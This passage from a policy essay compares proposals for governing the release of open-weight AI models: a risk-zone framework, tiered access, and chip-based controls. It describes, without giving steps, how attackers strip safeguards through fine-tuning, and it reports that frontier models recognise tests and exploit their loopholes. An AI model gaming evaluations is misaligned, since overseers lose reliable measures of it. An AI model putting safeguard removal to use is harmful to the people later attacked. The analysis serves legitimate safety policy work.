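The group could also begin with models that are already public, such as GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss. Experts from both countries could try to remove the safeguards, compare how dangerous the modified models were and find out why their scores differed. This would give the two governments a shared method for testing fine-tuned copies, though it would not make the public models safer. Neither the American framework nor the Chinese reviews are known to require such tests.

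Graylin sees the question of who would represent the United States in such a group as a more basic obstacle than Chinese motives, because Washington has neither a structure for carrying out a technical agreement with China nor the political support to sustain one. CAISI has the most relevant experience, but the Treasury leads both the dialogue and the work under the June order. Trump's opposition to global regulation does not rule out a working group, since its members could compare tests without regulating anyone. But to make those tests a condition for publishing weights, his administration would have to impose that condition on American open-weight developers, which it has so far chosen not to do.

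## Proposals for a shared rule on release

A working group of American and Chinese experts on open weights would need a draft rule to discuss, and three non-binding texts could give it a start. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a framework that guides a developer through its own decision on release. *Beyond the Binary*, the review by Özcan and colleagues, gives outside experts and governments a larger part in that decision. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that limits on release can push risks out of sight, and that governments should turn to the chips that run the models.

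### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues adapted a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory to suit models that anyone can download. Many of the framework's measures had assumed that the developer could control access, monitor use and withdraw a model. They kept its two kinds of limit. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards.

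To judge where a model stands, a developer considers four dimensions:

- deployment environment: where people will use the model, and under what controls
- threat source: who or what could cause harm, from criminals to well-meaning users who make mistakes
- enabling capability: what the model adds to an attack, especially any skill without which the attack would fail
- societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from harm, for example through cyber defences and checks on orders for synthetic DNA

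Tse and colleagues want one overall judgement of a model's environment, threats and capability instead of a separate test for each. Under their proposal, a model crosses a threshold when the three together exceed what society can absorb, so the same model can be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable later, once defences have improved.

One proposal is that an open model should count as reaching a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because it lacks the protection of access controls and more people can use it for attacks. The proposal distinguishes four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tricks, skilled developers who can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and groups with resources like the developer's. These groups can help one another. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and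 post the result, which an ordinary user can then run without special skill.

A developer therefore has to test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from the weights. Tests of the intact model show only the minimum an attacker could get from it. Testers need full access to the weights so that they can fine-tune the model on harmful material, edit its weights directly or merge it with another model, and then measure its abilities again. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference between intact and stripped models grows with model size, so they want developers to estimate it before training begins. Developers should also repeat tests after any material change in training, tools or form of release. Such a rule would cover cases like GLM-5.3, whose cyber skills jumped through further training alone.

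The results place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra measures | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users or approved purposes, or run the model as a service while deciding about the weights |
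| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting sites, users and defenders have to respond instead of the developer.

### One model in three situations

Tse and colleagues give no numerical thresholds, so the figures in this example are invented. A developer has a model that can attack hospital networks. The developer tests how often people without hacking skills succeed with the model's help, and sets the yellow line at 10% of attempts and the red line at 50%.

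| | Closed service | Open release now | Open release a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The developer's servers, with filters and monitoring | Any machine | Any machine |
| Threat source | Customers with verified accounts | Anyone, including people who download stripped copies | Anyone, including people who download stripped copies |
| Enabling capability | Intact model: 3 successes in 20 attempts | Stripped model: 12 in 20 | Stripped model: 5 in 20 against repaired networks |
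| Societal resilience | Many hospitals run old software | Many hospitals run old software | Most hospitals have repaired the flaws |
| Zone | Yellow | Red | Yellow |
| Decision | Offer the service to verified customers | Keep the weights private | Begin a staged release |

The model succeeds in 15% of attempts with its safeguards intact, far below the red line, but an open release crosses the line because attackers can strip the safeguards and raise the rate to 60%. A year later, the stripped model is no weaker, but the hospitals are better protected.

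The outcome also depends on who set the red line at 50%. If it had been 70%, the developer could have begun a staged release immediately. If a staged release ends in a public download, its controls end at that step, so the model should reach the green zone first. Tse and colleagues do not state this condition.

### What the framework leaves out

The framework's list of risks omits loss of human control. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. Their red zone refers to the earlier framework's red lines, which do cover loss of control, so a developer would have a limit but no advice on how to apply it to open weights. Even if open release does not make loss of control more likely, it makes the consequences harder to stop, because nobody can switch off every copy. DeepSeek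 includes the risk in its December 2026 release policy, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

The framework benefits from Z.AI's involvement because the company's staff know what a developer can realistically test before a launch. Outside researchers, including Stephen Casper, also gave feedback on the text. However, the framework presents Z.AI's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, even though the company published no threshold for withholding the model.

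### Tiered access in "Beyond the Binary"

Özcan and colleagues finished their review in July 2025, shortly before OpenAI published gpt-oss. They want the degree of openness to depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. They describe four kinds of access without numbering them as tiers:

- open download, which may remain suitable for most models
- verified access, in which only researchers with checked credentials can download the weights
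- a sandbox, in which researchers can experiment with the model but never receive the weights
- no release, if the developer cannot make any release safe

A frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would move from open download to verified access or a sandbox. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already do something similar by verifying users and holding them to security rules. The comparison is imperfect because one careless researcher could post model weights that strangers then use to attack others. A sandbox is safer for the most dangerous models, though it rules out some research.

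The developer has to supply the evidence. One possible format is the British AI Security Institute's "safety case", a structured argument that links a precise claim to the results supporting it. For example, a developer that claims its model cannot help a beginner make a nerve agent, even after fine-tuning, would have to show why its tests justify that claim.

The proposal divides the work among three groups.

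| Group | Members | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and enablers | Developers, funders, investors, open-source communities | Assess models before release, run the restricted channels, pay for better safeguards |
| Evaluators and standard-setters | AI safety institutes, specialists, international oversight bodies | Define thresholds and test methods |
| Implementers and enforcers | Governments, security agencies, public institutions | Turn standards into policy, watch for misuse, prepare society for attacks |

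Özcan and colleagues would eventually like a formal global standard, such as an ISO certificate, but expect creating one to take too long. They want the safety institutes to start work in the meantime, with permanent help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Institutes could also work with intelligence agencies, use classified information in their tests, and publish guidance that does not reveal it.

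This gives outsiders more power than the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework does, but it also sets no actual limits. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that verified access and sandboxes need money and staff for as long as they run, and that some future models may not be safe enough for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

### The case for governing hardware

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that closing models without offering a supervised alternative doesn't solve the problem, because he expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies, and providers outside Western regulation. Poorer countries would lose the most, because few of them can train their own models. One study he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of these have the graphics chips that AI needs.

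His evidence that restrictions displace activity comes mostly from related problems. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that staff at their organisations were using banned public AI tools. These examples show people evading controls on things they can already get, so they are weaker evidence about a model whose weights nobody has published. With no copy to use in secret, users would have to switch to a different model, which might be less dangerous.

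Gomes also argues that keeping weights closed does not fix weak safeguards. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model for less than $0.20, using ten training examples and the company's own fine-tuning service. But a company can inspect or close such a service.

He would therefore put controls into the chips. One design, called FlexHEG, adds a tamper-proof case and a small processor that checks whether a chip follows agreed rules. It could confirm that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing the model. Gomes proposes three rules to begin with:

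1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on approved machines, so that nobody can copy them without permission.
3. Chips report regularly to a licensing authority and lose some of their abilities if they fail to report.

An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check the records and investigate suspicious patterns. It could withdraw a certificate after repeated violations, and member states could respond to serious violations with export controls. Gomes's six priorities for governments are pilot projects, talks on this body, several layers of safeguards, legal liability for commercial distributors, protection of civil liberties, and easier exports for chipmakers that build in certified safety features.

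Much of the technology is immature. Chips already in data centres would run for years with few or no controls, and controls on new chips would depend on cooperation from a few companies, mainly Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Most secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that outsiders cannot read or alter, still run on ordinary processors. In tests with DeepSeek models, graphics chips were on average about 12 times faster. One system moved a secure enclave between machines in 0.7 seconds, but with at most 16 kilobytes of data, while the weights of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes.

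His rules also fit open weights less well than he suggests. He writes that they do not restrict how people deploy models, but if a model runs only on approved machines, not everyone can download and use it. The record of large training runs would also not include the fine-tuning that removes safeguards, a gap Gomes also criticises in the EU's compute thresholds.

His argument is more useful as a condition on the other two proposals than as a replacement for them. He accepts that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and he expects less displacement if governments pair the limits with monitored, subsidised cloud access. Özcan and colleagues' sandboxes could provide that access if researchers in Nairobi or Brasília can use them.

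### One developer outside the rule

The effect of any rule on release depends on which developers follow it, and some may ignore it. Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, can each build a model that breaks into hospital networks. Without a rule, A would publish its weights today, B in one month, C in two and D in three.

| Developers that follow the rule | First dangerous model that anyone can download |
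|---|---|
| None | A's, today |
| A | B's, in one month |
| A and B | C's, in two months |
| A, B and C | D's, in three months |
| B, C and D | A's, today |

The delay a shared release rule achieves depends on how far its members are ahead of the best developer outside it, and the number of signatories is a poor guide to that lead. The rule achieves a three-month delay if developers A, B and C join, but none if B, C and D join.

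Closed models' lead over open-weight models can be short. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 the same month, and that by July R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. They add that these benchmarks do not match the risks Anthropic had measured, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous.

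### When a delay is worth having

The value of a three-month delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose the model would cause ten extra break-ins a month at hospitals until they repaired their software, which takes nine months. If hospitals learn of the danger only when D publishes, they suffer 90 break-ins, the same number as without the rule, but starting three months later. If A warns them when it decides to hold its model back, they have completed three months of repairs by the time D publishes, and suffer 60.

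The same warning would prevent every break-in if the repairs took three months, but would only reduce the total from 600 to 570 if hospitals had to replace equipment over five years. A delay is therefore most useful when the danger is specific, somebody warns the people who can act, and they can act quickly. Papadatos objects that criminals adapt faster than hospitals, which is a reason to give hospitals a head start, but also to expect that a short one will not be enough. A delay that nobody uses to prepare still has some value if better defences are coming anyway.

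The delay also makes universities and small firms wait three months for a cheaper model, and it keeps defenders from running the model on their own machines until then. The harm is modest if A offers them its model as a service in the meantime, but greater for a country that A's government has cut off.

### After the first release

Once D has published its model, similar models from A, B and C add little to what attackers can already do. The marginal risk of releasing them falls, although none of them has been made safer. A, B and C also have a commercial reason to publish quickly, before users settle on D's model.

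Under its release policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode describes three levels of requirements. DeepSeek may publish a model weaker than the best open one, but a model that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. For a model at the frontier, DeepSeek must document a sufficient safety margin below its red lines. A rival's release can therefore lower the requirements for an unchanged DeepSeek model.

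DeepSeek's policy has strengths that a common rule could copy. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's website does not allow the company to publish the weights, and the company switches off the service's protections when it tests models for possible download. The policy also judges each danger separately, which helps because a model can be average overall but exceptional at one dangerous task.

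OpenAI used a similar comparison for gpt-oss, publishing the weights after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this comparison a moving target. They write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

Comparing abilities can also miss part of the added risk. If D's model needs a data centre and A's runs on a laptop, A's release gives many more criminals the same ability. And if each developer may release a model once another has done so, they all have a reason to wait for someone else to go first and take the blame.

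A fixed red line would remove that incentive, but companies A, B and C might then withhold models for years after attackers had an equivalent. A common rule could instead let members publish once they had jointly found that a capability was already public. That would be slower than letting each company decide for itself, but it would make the total increase in risk visible.

### Restraint without a common rule

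Chinese developers, who are the most likely to stay outside a Western-led rule, have recently shown some restraint. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their latest models' skill at cyberattacks. China's commerce ministry has also drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

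An agreement could build on Beijing's restraint. But an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber skills as strategic assets, so that restraint may not last until hospitals are ready.

Reducing a model's dangerous skills is also imprecise. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material from a model's training data, yet the model scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. Outsiders can rarely check such efforts before release. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, cites an October analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found that only 3.6%, or about 31, had published safety test results.

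### Who would set the thresholds

Everyone who might set a threshold has an interest in the result or limited knowledge. Actualno reports that DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning, and that the company documents its safety margins internally. Governments know more about threats to their own security, but they can choose limits that hurt foreign competitors.

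Independent experts disagree as well. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological risk. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and found that these could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. RAND examined general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. A government could cite the first report to justify continued monitoring, or the second to justify taking action.

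Yet both reports stated that the AI systems of the time could not fully automate the creation of a biological threat and that users still needed considerable expertise. Experts who disagree about urgency can therefore agree on a narrow statement of what a model can do. A common threshold could be a similarly narrow statement, such as a task that a model must not enable a beginner to complete. Governments could decide what to do once a model reaches that threshold.

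Differences in societal resilience make a shared rule harder to design. A release threshold that rises with a society's defences suits a service offered in one country, but published weights reach every country at once. If the least prepared country sets the limit, developers may hardly ever publish a powerful model, while a limit set by the best prepared country exposes others to risks they did not accept. Richer countries could reduce this conflict by paying for better defences where they are weakest, which would also allow earlier releases.

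### Who would do the testing

A developer knows its model best and can start testing during training, but it is judging its own product. A public institute is more independent, though institutes differ in what they look for. Özcan and colleagues found that the British institute concentrated on frontier risks, while Singapore's seemed more interested in particular applications.

National security is also an obstacle. A foreign institute that received the weights before release would hold a company's trade secret and possibly a working cyberweapon. Moonshot would be reluctant to send unreleased weights to Washington, as would OpenAI to send its own to Beijing.

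Institutes could divide the testing. An institute in the developer's own country could run an agreed test before release, and foreign institutes could repeat it on the public weights. Loke and Casper see being able to repeat tests this way as an advantage of open models.

Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. They also cite research showing that common testing methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Passing a test should therefore count for less than failing one, whoever runs it.

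### The fear of protecting incumbents

Many supporters of open models suspect that a release rule would mainly help the leading companies. Large companies can afford lawyers and months of testing, while a new competitor may run out of money. Companies that sell closed models would also keep earning from a capability that open developers could not yet publish. Gomes sees a similar danger in his own proposal, because controls that belong to one chipmaker or country would strengthen that owner's position. He suggests open technical standards and enforcement that requires several parties' consent.

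One reply is that the rule would cover very few developers. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier in risky fields and ask for only light checks on models well below the frontier. Anyone who can train a frontier model can usually pay to test it, and governments could fund tests for university projects. Özcan and colleagues share Loke and Casper's fear that one disaster could end open release, which would hurt small developers more than testing would.

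This reply works only if the threshold is defined by a danger and applies to closed models too. A rule based on rank, like DeepSeek's comparison with the frontier, makes an open model harder to release as it catches up, which would help the companies with the best closed models keep their lead. If the threshold were instead the ability to break into a hospital network, a closed model that crossed it would also need stronger protection, and an open model could lead in every other field without being restricted.
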